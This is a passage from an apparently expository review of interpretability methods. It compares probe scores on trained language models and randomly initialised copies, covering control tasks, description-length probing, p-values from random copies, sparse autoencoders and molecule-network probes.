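The table also shows that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. The same linear probe scores between 65.2 and 75.7 across networks. Selectivity can therefore rise because a layer encodes word identity less clearly, even if parts of speech are no easier to decode. Selectivity rises by 5.4 points from ELMo's first layer to its second, while accuracy on the real tags falls by 0.6. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a method that obtains labels by prompting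 the language model. The method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the assumption that a control task measures only what the probe can learn by itself.

Selectivity also does not replace the random-initialisation baseline, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. The linear probe's selectivity is already 20.6 on the untrained BiLSTM, presumably because of the trained word vectors underneath. It is 5.4 points higher on ELMo's first layer and 10.8 points higher on its second, and only these increases can reflect the training of the LSTM layers.

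A control task also has to match the shortcut that a probe might take. In tagging, the obvious shortcut is memorising words, but other tasks have different ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the shuffled control by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which position alone could not have produced.

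### Why a large probe can memorise

Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem, which Wieting and Kiela cited to explain the benefit of wide random encoders, also describes how much a linear probe can memorise. There are 2ⁿ ways to give n points one of two labels. Cover counted how many of these labellings a flat boundary through the origin can separate, for points in d dimensions with no special alignments:

C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ].

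Linear probes have an offset, which lets their boundary miss the origin and counts as one extra dimension. For four points in a plane, d is therefore 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings a linear probe cannot produce are those in which diagonally opposite corners match and adjacent corners differ. They correspond to the earlier task of judging whether two yes-or-no facts agree, which needed an extra ReLU unit.

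When n is no larger than d, the formula gives 2ⁿ, so a linear probe can fit every labelling, including meaningless ones. At n = 2d it can fit exactly half of them, and the fraction falls very fast as n increases further. A linear probe on ELMo's 1,024-dimensional hidden states can fit every two-way labelling of 1,025 points, half the labellings of 2,050 points, and fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ of the labellings of 3,000 points.

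Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reaches 71.2% accuracy on a control task, even though the training set contains 950,028 tokens. Occurrences of the same word have similar hidden states and share a control tag, so the probe mostly needs to fit one arbitrary label per word rather than one per token. Common words also make up most of any text, so a probe that has memorised the tags of the thousand or so most frequent words will already label the majority of tokens correctly. This probably explains much of the probe's accuracy.

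An MLP can fit many more arbitrary labels than a linear probe because it also learns the features that its last layer separates. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights, or one for every 21 training tokens. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has about 1.07 million, slightly more than one per token, and an MLP with two such layers has about 2.07 million. The newspaper text has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, so a probe of this size has dozens of weights for each word's arbitrary label.

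### Description length

To use selectivity, a researcher must invent a second task and choose a probe that does badly on it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how difficult the real task is for the probe. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending the label takes −log₂ p bits: 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.15 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 1. But Bob has no trained probe at the start, so the message needs extra bits to make up for this.

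In the online code, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels without using a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe to send the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all n labels. The total length is

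L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(yₜᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₍ᵢ₊₁₎ | xₜᵢ₊₁, …, xₜ₍ᵢ₊₁₎), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1,

where x stands for the hidden states, y for the labels, and θᵢ for the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. The block that this probe encodes runs from label number tᵢ + 1 to label number t₍ᵢ₊₁₎, and the last boundary, t_S, equals n. Voita and Titov placed the boundaries at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data.

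An invented example has 16 labels of 4 possible kinds, sent in blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8. For simplicity, each probe assigns the same probability to every correct label in a block.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has seen | Trained network: p | Bits | Random network: p | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
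| 9–16 | 8 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| Total | | | 8.5 | | 14.6 |

Without any probe, the message would take 32 bits. Suppose that, once trained on all 16 labels, both probes reach the same accuracy on new data. Accuracy would then show no gain over the random network, but the random network's code is still 6 bits longer because its probe learned more slowly. Zhang and Bowman found the same kind of difference by training their probes on fewer labels. The online code length combines results from the whole range of training-set sizes into one number.

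Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. Training minimises the combined code length of the weights and labels, and removes units that don't help shorten it. The probe began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On ELMo's first layer, training left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for control tags.

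Description length is most useful where accuracy is misleading. The MLP probe on ELMo's word vectors predicted the control tags more accurately than the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), since control tags depend on the word alone. The online code for the control tags was nevertheless much longer, 302 kilobits against 173. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also ranked ELMo's two LSTM layers the same way for every random seed they tried, while the ranking by accuracy varied.

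They then compared trained ELMo with an untrained version that kept the trained word vectors but had random orthonormal matrices in place of all the weights above them. The table shows accuracy and online code length for the first LSTM layer on seven labelling tasks. The last two columns show the untrained network's error rate and code length divided by the trained network's.

| Task | Accuracy: trained | Untrained | Kilobits: trained | Untrained | Error ratio | Code ratio |
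|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 | 1.95 | 1.53 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| Kind of named entity | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Semantic role | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 | 1.93 | 1.72 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| Relation between nouns | 75.2 | 69.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 1.25 | 1.34 |

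The untrained network needs between 27% and 90% more bits. Voita and Titov present this as a difference that accuracy conceals. But the untrained network also makes nearly twice as many errors, even though the accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7% look close. On most of the tasks, the ratio of error rates is close to the ratio of description lengths, so comparing error rates would have led to much the same conclusion about trained and random ELMo. The stronger reasons to use description length are its results on control tasks and its stability.

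The two codes can also give opposite results. For coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) in ELMo's second layer, the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits) than for the untrained one (65 kilobits), but the variational code was slightly longer for the trained network (56.8 kilobits) than for the untrained one (54.3 kilobits). A claim that training made coreference easier to read from that layer therefore depends on which code the researcher chose.

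### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that holding a probe back is a mistake. They take the goal of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between the label T and the hidden state R. Any probe q gives a lower bound on it:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average cross-entropy, in bits per label, on data from the same source. A more accurate estimate of the label's probability tightens the bound, so researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. On this view, the representation encoding the structure and the probe learning the task are not competing explanations, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the representation.

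The data-processing inequality implies that hidden states cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that the language model BERT never produces the same vector for two different tokens in context. One could then, in principle, reconstruct the sentence from its hidden states, so they cannot contain less information either. Under this assumption, we can conclude that the two amounts are equal without running a probe.

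None of this depends on training. Pimentel and colleagues remark that even vectors drawn at random would almost never coincide, so the assumption is just as plausible for an untrained network. If so, the trained network, its random copy and the raw text all contain the same information about parts of speech, and an ideal probe would score the same on all three. A gain over the random-initialisation floor can then only mean that training made the information easier to extract. (The proof ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which matters once averaging has made hidden states nearly identical.)

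Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks too. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising well, since learning a language involves a great deal of memorising. They also point out that control tasks remove ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. A lookup table with no learned weights can solve such a task as well as anything can, so control tasks are an odd standard for judging probes of language.

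Their own estimates still partly measured how easy the labels were to extract, even though they searched for the strongest probe. For part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages, they trained 50 deep MLP probes for each estimate and kept the best. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText vectors, which depend only on the word. BERT had the higher estimate in only five of the languages, and in Turkish its estimate was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's. Under their assumption, BERT cannot contain less information than fastText, because its hidden state determines the word and therefore the word's fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative differences to probes that had too little data to learn the mapping.

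They accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract and recommend that future work define ease of extraction rigorously, but they do not attempt a definition. Voita and Titov reply that description length already provides one. It is the sum of the bits needed to encode the labels, which mutual information limits, and the bits needed to encode the probe, which reflect the effort of extraction. Two networks with identical information can therefore have codes of very different lengths.

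Ease of extraction is a reasonable quantity to measure because a network's later layers, like a probe, can each apply only a limited function to the hidden state they receive. Information that takes a million-weight classifier to decode may be useless to them. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of simple probes, citing Saphra and Lopez. Their objection doesn't invalidate the random-initialisation baseline, but it limits how a gain over that baseline can be described. On their assumptions, training cannot have added syntactic information, but it can have made syntax more readable for a linear probe with 40,000 labelled sentences.

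The qualification about the probe is essential because there is no single scale of ease. Pimentel and colleagues note that an MLP with one hidden layer can represent any function if the layer is wide enough, so the number of layers is a poor measure of a probe's complexity. Description length also depends on the choice of probe, because Alice and Bob must agree on one before they start.

### Test items that repeat the training data

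*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) looks to the datasets for the cause of the similar scores. It examines 17 edge-probing datasets, in which a probe labels a word or phrase, or a pair of them, using only their hidden states. Many test items also occurred in the training data. By its count, a probe could answer 97.1% of the part-of-speech items from the Penn Treebank (the newspaper text that Hewitt and Liang used) by recalling a label from training.

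Ray Choudhury and Kalra probed BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, along with randomly initialised copies of both. They then removed the test items that a probe could answer from memory. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on BERT before and after this removal. The scores for all items are calculated from the percentage drops the paper reports.

| Task and dataset | Items removed | All items: trained | Random | Remaining items: trained | Random |
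|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 97.1% | 96.8 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| Part of speech, English Web Treebank | 89.7% | 94.4 | 63.5 | 79.7 | 25.9 |
| Named entities, OntoNotes | 70.5% | 92.9 | 50.7 | 88.0 | 35.8 |
| Grammatical relation, Penn Treebank | 62.2% | 86.6 | 52.6 | 78.6 | 33.6 |
| Whether two words are linked, Penn Treebank | 68.0% | 68.9 | 66.3 | 64.5 | 63.1 |

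On the first four rows, the random copy loses far more than trained BERT. It had relied heavily on repeated words, as the memorisation account predicts. The random copies had the larger drop in 11 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased test items explain much of the similarity between trained and random encoders, and that simple probes can detect the difference once those items are removed.

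For linear probes on BERT, filtering widened an existing gap, so "restoring" overstates the result. On Penn Treebank tags, the trained network led by 31 points before filtering and 59 afterwards. One likely reason for the large initial gap is that these random copies had random word vectors, whereas the untrained versions of ELMo kept trained ones. With an MLP probe, the initial gap was only 14 points. The MLP raised the random copy's score on all Penn Treebank items to 82.9, 17 points above the linear probe, but improved trained BERT by only 0.3. Filtering then widened the MLP's gap to 35 points. On the random network, the MLP had used its extra capacity mostly to memorise words, which raised its score on repeated test items.

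The filter also keeps only about 1,600 of the 56,684 part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank test set. It removes the items that can be answered from word identity, so the selection itself produces some of the wider gap. The filtered scores are good evidence of how the probes reached their original accuracy, but they don't estimate the gain on ordinary text.

Filtering produced no gap between trained BERT and the random copy on the last row, where the linear probe must predict whether two words are grammatically linked. The probe received the average of the two words' hidden states. A linear function of that average is a sum of separate scores for each word, so it cannot take into account how the two words relate. An MLP can, and on the remaining items it scored 86.7 for trained BERT and 80.1 for the random copy, an effect of training that the linear probe was too weak to show.

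Ray Choudhury and Kalra also doubt that description length is needed. For simple classes of model and large datasets, a standard approximation gives the model's description length as (p/2) log n, where p is the number of weights and n the number of examples. This length doesn't depend on the content of the hidden states, so it would be the same for a trained network and a random one. They accept that the approximation fails for complex neural networks, and it clearly fails for Voita and Titov's large MLP. With 2.07 million weights and 950,028 examples, it gives about 20,000 kilobits, while the whole online code for real tags on ELMo's first layer took 96 kilobits. Even where the approximation holds, the number of bits needed to send the labels depends on how well the probe predicts them, which can differ between the two networks.

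## BERT and Pythia compared with a hundred randomised copies

With only one or two random copies of a network, a researcher can't tell whether a small gain comes from training or from an unlucky draw of random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore compares the trained network with many random copies in a hypothesis test. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while scanning it with MRI. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that appeared to predict social emotions. The first version of the paper, posted in December 2025, used 20 random copies in each test, and a revised version used 100.

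### A p-value from random copies

The null hypothesis is that the trained network's score is the kind of score that random computation produces. To test it, the researcher draws B random copies, trains the same kind of probe on each, and counts the copies that score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies scoring at least as high) / (B + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true, the trained network's score is one more draw from the same distribution as the copies' scores, so each of the B + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest (ignoring ties). The trained network therefore has a probability of 1/(B + 1) of beating every copy by chance, which is also the p-value it gets if it does. The added 1s in the formula count the trained network itself and ensure that a p-value of α or less occurs by chance with a probability of at most α. Without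 them, a network that beat all its copies would get a p-value of 0, even though it could have beaten them by chance.

The smallest p-value the test can give is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 copies and 1/101, or 0.0099, with 100. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but with 20 copies, a single copy that matches or beats the trained network raises the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 copies, up to four can do so and the p-value stays below 0.05. Reporting a p-value of 0.001 would require at least 999 copies.

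This is a one-sided test, so it cannot detect when training makes a property harder to read. For example, when Conneau and colleagues trained an encoder on translation, its word content score fell by about 30 points. A hundred random copies would probably all score higher than such an encoder, giving a p-value of 1. To test for a loss, the researcher has to count the copies that score no higher than the trained network.

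### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

The first test used IMDb, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. *The Dead Salmons* averaged the hidden states of BERT-base, the 12-layer version of BERT, over each text and trained a linear probe for sentiment at every layer. It used 1,000 texts and 10-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on nine tenths of the data, tests it on the remaining tenth, and repeats with a different tenth until every text has been tested once. For 100 random copies with 12 layers each, this requires 12,000 small probes, which an ordinary computer can fit fairly quickly.

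All layers of pretrained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random copies. The significance threshold was 0.05, so at least five of the 100 copies did as well as pretrained BERT at each layer. The effect size relative to the copies still rose clearly towards the later layers.

Averaging helps explain how random copies could do so well. A random transformer keeps much of each token's identity, so the average hidden state of a review is roughly a random projection of its word counts. A linear probe on this average can learn a score for each common word, such as a negative one for "awful", from the labelled reviews that contain it, and then add up the scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a task whose labels cannot be linearly decoded from the tokens as a useful contrast.

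Language models may still learn about sentiment despite this result, since GPT-2's pretrained weights beat random ones by more than 28 points in Tsou and colleagues' experiment with tweets. Their probes trained on only 300 short texts, so many words in the test tweets would have been new to them, which puts a random network at a disadvantage. The BERT probes trained on 900 texts at a time, and film reviewers tend to reuse a few words of praise and criticism. The amount and kind of text are a likely explanation for the different results, but the two studies also used different networks.

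The second test used logistic regression probes to predict each word's part of speech from its hidden state, on 500 sentences of news text from the CoNLL-2003 dataset. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier work. The effects were large relative to a baseline that always names the most common tag, but much smaller relative to the random copies, which only the middle layers still significantly outperformed.

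This result is hard to reconcile with that of Ray Choudhury and Kalra, whose linear probe for part of speech scored 31 points higher on trained BERT than on a random copy. Scores on random copies would have to vary enormously to hide a gap of that size. The smaller number of labelled sentences is probably not the reason, because Zhang and Bowman found that the advantage of trained models over random ones on this task grows when labels are scarce. Copies that kept BERT's trained embeddings would be much harder to beat, since those embeddings indicate a word's usual part of speech. But the paper describes its copies as random reinitialisations of the model, which suggests that the embeddings were random too and leaves the discrepancy unexplained.

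The third test used Pythia-160m, an open language model with about 160 million parameters. Its inputs were names of places around the world, from a dataset that Gurnee and Tegmark had used to probe Llama-2. The paper averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each name and trained a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict latitude and longitude. All 100 copies kept Pythia's trained embeddings and had new random weights only in the transformer blocks.

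The trained embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so they already contain a good deal of geography. This is plausible, since parts of place names often point to a language or region. After the random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. Each random block adds something unrelated to geography to the hidden state, which makes the coordinates harder to read. (The first version of the paper gives the embeddings' R² as 0.12, which must be a mistake, because it also describes the change to 0.38 as a decrease.)

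Pythia's trained layers scored slightly higher than the random copies, and by the final layers the difference was highly significant, with a Z of about 25. Z is the size of the gap in standard deviations of the baseline's scores. The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space "beyond the geometry inherent in the embeddings", but beating the random copies isn't enough to support this. A trained last layer with an R² of 0.42, for example, would beat the random copies' 0.38 but still score below the embeddings' 0.45. This would show only that the trained blocks lost less of the information in the embeddings than the random blocks did. To show that the trained blocks made geography easier to read, their R² must also exceed that of the embeddings.

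### Which weights to randomise

The randomised copies of Pythia kept the trained embeddings, so the test was narrower than one with all weights randomised. The table lists four ways to build a comparison network.

| Comparison network | What it keeps from training | What a gain over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | Nothing | Training as a whole made the property easier to read |
| Blocks redrawn, embeddings kept | The token embeddings | The trained blocks preserve or extract more than random blocks on the same embeddings |
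| One block redrawn | All other weights | The training of that block contributes to what the probe reads |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training made the property easier to read |

A network's gain in probe accuracy can depend on which kind of randomised copy it is compared with. If the embeddings supply nearly all of the score, as they did for tense in Conneau and colleagues' encoders, the gain will be large over a copy with randomised embeddings and close to zero over a copy that keeps the trained ones.

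When a single block's weights are redrawn at random, the effect on accuracy depends on where the probe is placed. Because of the residual connection, the random block's output still contains everything that earlier blocks added to the hidden state, so a probe directly after it measures what is lost when only this block is untrained. Later blocks receive input unlike any in their training and may process it badly, so accuracy at the last layer can drop even if the redrawn block had nothing to do with the property.

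A partly trained checkpoint is a more realistic baseline than a random network, because training has already shaped the size and structure of its weights. But it can also have already learned the property being probed. If a network learns parts of speech in the first tenth of training, comparing the fully trained network with a checkpoint from halfway through will show little or no gain.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the hidden states and shuffled labels as possible nulls. For an ordinary linear probe, rotations are useless. A rotation Q leaves all dot products unchanged, so for any hidden state h and probe weights w,

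(Qw)·(Qh) = w·h.

The probe can rotate its weights along with the data, without increasing their size, and make the same predictions. All B rotated copies therefore tie with the original, and the p-value is (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1. Rotations suit methods that look for meaning in single dimensions of the hidden state, because a rotation mixes the dimensions. Shuffling the labels gives the standard permutation test, which shows whether the hidden states contain any information about the labels. Random networks often pass this test too, so it can't show that training made a difference.

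Researchers must also choose how large the random weights should be. The step-0 checkpoint has the small weights that the developers chose for the start of training, while a trained network's weights may have a quite different scale. Heap, Lawson and colleagues compared both options in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, later an ICLR 2026 paper). For their "re-randomised" networks, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One version also redrew the embeddings, while another kept the trained embeddings and the trained matrix that turns the final hidden state into predictions.

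The scale of the weights affects how a random transformer mixes information. In Chi and colleagues' analysis, attention was nearly uniform because the match scores had a variance of only about 0.008. This variance is proportional to the product of the variances of the query and key weights. If training had tripled the standard deviation of both, a re-randomised copy would have match scores with a variance 81 times as large, about 0.65. Its attention would be far from uniform, so it would blend fewer tokens together than the step-0 checkpoint.

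Comparing a trained model with its step-0 checkpoint therefore measures how training changed both the size and the arrangement of the weights. Matching the variance of the random weights to that of the trained weights removes the difference in size, so the comparison measures only the arrangement. Neither baseline suits every purpose, so a paper should report which one it used.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

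Heap and colleagues used these random networks to test sparse autoencoders rather than probes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a hidden state from a large pool of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. In their main experiments, there were 64 times as many latents as dimensions in the hidden state, and 32 latents were active for each token. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to a single concept. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder is trained without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each latent responds to.

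There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so another language model usually interprets them. Heap and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B read passages in which a latent was active and write an explanation of the latent. They then had it use the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in passages matched the latent's real activity. They scored these judgements by AUC for 100 latents from each autoencoder.

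The comparison covered Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network, the two re-randomised versions and the step-0 checkpoint overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored relatively low. This agrees with an earlier study of one-layer transformers, where the scores did separate trained from random networks. The random networks were also broadly similar to the trained ones in how well the autoencoder reconstructed their hidden states. The re-randomised versions were closer to the trained model than the step-0 checkpoint, probably because their weight sizes matched the trained model's.

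Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token appeared. The explanations then scored close to chance. In the random networks, a token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so a latent can respond to that one token. For example, a latent in layer 20 of a re-randomised Pythia-6.9B was active on "Stark" in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Llama wrongly explained it as representing people or entities with authority over something. Latents that respond to a single token are still easy to explain, and they can give a random network a high average score.

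To distinguish trained networks from random ones, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later latents respond to more general concepts. In the random models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. Some latents in trained Pythia-6.9B also had both high entropy and a good explanation, which was rare in the random versions. This difference was not visible in the average explanation score. Probing studies have the same problem when a probe on a random copy reaches high accuracy on parts of speech by recognising words.

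Why should random hidden states break down into sparse latents at all? One explanation is that the input is already a sparse mixture. If a vector x is the sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and most entries of z are zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The same few features are active, but along new directions. Heap and colleagues also found evidence for a second explanation. When they passed GloVe word vectors through a random two-layer ReLU network, an autoencoder could reconstruct the outputs with fewer active latents than it needed for the inputs. A random network may therefore make its input look sparser than it was. Heap and colleagues don't determine which effect is more important in transformers, and they tested only Pythia models on one collection of web text. They also stress that their results don't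 show that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They froze the random directions of the latents, froze the random weights that determine when a latent is active, or let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, these autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for predicting concepts from individual latents, and 0.73 and 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge.

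Heap and colleagues varied the language model to see how much of the score depends on its training, whereas Korznikov and colleagues varied the autoencoder to see how much depends on what it learned. Random networks and control tasks differ in a similar way in probing. The limit on movement was fairly loose, since the directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. They could turn by up to 37 degrees, so that version of the autoencoder could still learn a good deal.

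### When a result is or isn't significant

If a network fails the test, the gain may be real but too small to stand out from the differences between copies. In a hypothetical example, a probe scores 0.78 on the trained network and averages 0.75 on the random copies, a gain of 0.03. If the copies' scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, about seven out of 100 copies will reach 0.78 by chance, and the p-value will be about 0.08. If the standard deviation is 0.005, almost certainly none will, and the same gain will have a p-value of 0.0099.

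Drawing more copies gives a better estimate of how much the copies vary but does not make them vary less. A larger test set can help, because part of the variation comes from the choice of test items. With 1,000 items and a true accuracy of 80%, measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, though some of this error cancels out in the comparison because the trained network and its copies share the same items. Increasing the probe's training data makes the scores more stable, but it also gives the probes on random copies more chances to memorise words, which can raise the floor and shrink the gain.

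The opposite problem occurs when the copies hardly differ from one another. In the Pythia test, all copies shared the same trained embeddings, so their scores were probably close together. A Z of 25 can then correspond to a small gain in R². If the copies' standard deviation were 0.002, for example, the gain would be 0.05. The p-value doesn't show the size of the effect either. With 100 copies its minimum is 0.0099, and the trained network reaches that by beating every copy, whether narrowly or by 30 points. Researchers therefore need to report the gain itself, in accuracy or R², alongside the p-value.

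Testing every layer separately raises the risk of a false positive. The paper claims that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if all the weights are random, but up to one random network in 20 would still pass a single test at a threshold of 0.05. If BERT's 12 layers were independent, a random network would have a 46% chance of passing at one or more of them. The real figure is lower because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/12, or about 0.004. No layer could pass that threshold with 100 copies, and the researcher would need at least 239. Comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each copy requires only one test, so 100 copies are enough. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the part-of-speech result anyway, because several adjacent layers passed and earlier studies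 would have predicted those layers.

The p-value also accounts only for uncertainty from the draw of random weights, not for how the result would change with other sentences or a second pretrained BERT. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the analysis on resampled data and, where possible, on other datasets, seeds and checkpoints. Resampling takes little compute because the researcher can save the hidden states and reuse them. Pretraining a second model takes much more, so most studies have only one.

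A random copy also differs from the trained network in ways other than what it has learned about the property, such as the scale of its hidden states. Scale affects any probe that penalises large weights. If one network's hidden states are ten times as large as another's but otherwise identical, its probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, so the penalty is a hundredth as large and the probe can fit its training data more closely. To avoid this, researchers can rescale the hidden states of every network to the same variance or tune the penalty separately for each copy.

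Rescaling doesn't remove differences in geometry. Random blocks tend to make all hidden states similar, and training may spread them out in a way that helps a probe with almost any label. A significant gain on parts of speech could then mean only that labels in general became easier to probe. Running the same comparison on a control task with arbitrary tags can test for this. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, for instance, did better on ELMo's first layer than on the untrained BiLSTM for real tags but worse for arbitrary ones, so a general improvement cannot explain the gain on real tags.

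## Molecules, tool calls and semantic roles: three studies with an untrained copy

Three studies from 2026 compared a trained network with an untrained copy and got different results. In a network that designs molecules, training hardly changed any probe score. In a language model that calls software tools, training clearly raised the score, although the order of the calls alone predicted the labels better than the untrained copy did. In small language models probed for semantic roles, training raised the score by 12 to 19 points when the word embeddings could adapt to the task, and by less than 4 when they couldn't.

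### A network that designs molecules

SynFlowNet is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that learns to produce varied, high-reward results. It builds molecules step by step from purchasable chemicals, using documented reactions. Its reward was QED, a standard estimate of how drug-like a molecule is. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) asked which chemical properties a probe can read from SynFlowNet's hidden states.

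They took one 256-dimensional hidden state for each of 32,054 molecules, pooled over the atoms at the last layer, and trained eleven linear probes. Seven predicted numerical properties: drug-likeness, molecular weight, size, polarity, lipophilicity, flexibility and a ring-based complexity score. Four predicted whether the molecule contains boron, a halogen, an aromatic ring or a urea group. Size is molecular weight divided by 500, so the probes cover ten distinct properties. R² was 0.996 for size and 0.586 for drug-likeness. The halogen probe had an AUC of 1.000, where AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

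The first control shuffled the labels, and AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, close to chance.

For the second control, an input floor, the same linear probes received simple counts and a "fingerprint" of the small groups of atoms in each molecule. A S and colleagues removed any count that directly defined the property being probed. SynFlowNet's largest lead over this control was 0.036, on complexity. The control did better on four properties, by 0.202 on flexibility, 0.077 on urea, 0.073 on lipophilicity and 0.026 on drug-likeness.

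The result changed when the test molecules had ring frameworks absent from the training data. On drug-likeness, the control's R² fell from 0.612 to 0.568, while SynFlowNet's rose by 0.001, which put SynFlowNet 0.019 ahead. Without a further control, this lead does not establish that SynFlowNet had learned some chemistry that carries over to unfamiliar molecules.

For the third control, A S and colleagues built the same network, with four layers and 2.9 million weights, and left it at its random initialisation. Probes on this copy scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained network for every property. Training helped most on flexibility. On drug-likeness, the property that SynFlowNet's training rewards, R² was 0.581 for the untrained copy and 0.586 for the trained network. This difference of 0.005 is well below the spread of 0.016 between repetitions with different data splits. On size and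 molecular weight, the untrained copy did slightly better.

These scores are less surprising because all eleven properties follow from the molecule's structure, which the network receives as a graph of atoms and bonds. For example, the list of atoms shows whether a molecule contains bromine, so random layers only need to preserve that information. A S and colleagues conclude that the probe scores reflect the architecture and input features and are not evidence of learned chemistry. They tested only one untrained copy, and only on the random split, so their results don't show whether an untrained network would also keep its score on unfamiliar ring frameworks.

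### What the molecule probes could not detect

Training did achieve something, because the trained network can generate high-reward molecules that chemists could make and the untrained one cannot. SynFlowNet never has to output how drug-like a molecule is, since separate software calculates the reward. It has to choose which reaction to use, which chemical to add and when to stop. None of the eleven probes tests for anything of this kind, so they were poorly suited to detecting what the network learned. A more informative probe might take unfinished molecules and predict the reward of the molecules that the network goes on to build from them. That reward depends on later choices, so it can't be read directly from the current structure.

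Using a linear probe may also have hidden a gain on drug-likeness. QED is a fixed but nonlinear function of properties that chemistry software can calculate, and even the input control reached an R² of only 0.612. A linear probe may therefore be unable to score much higher, whatever the hidden states contain. A S and colleagues did not compare MLP probes for drug-likeness on the trained and untrained networks.

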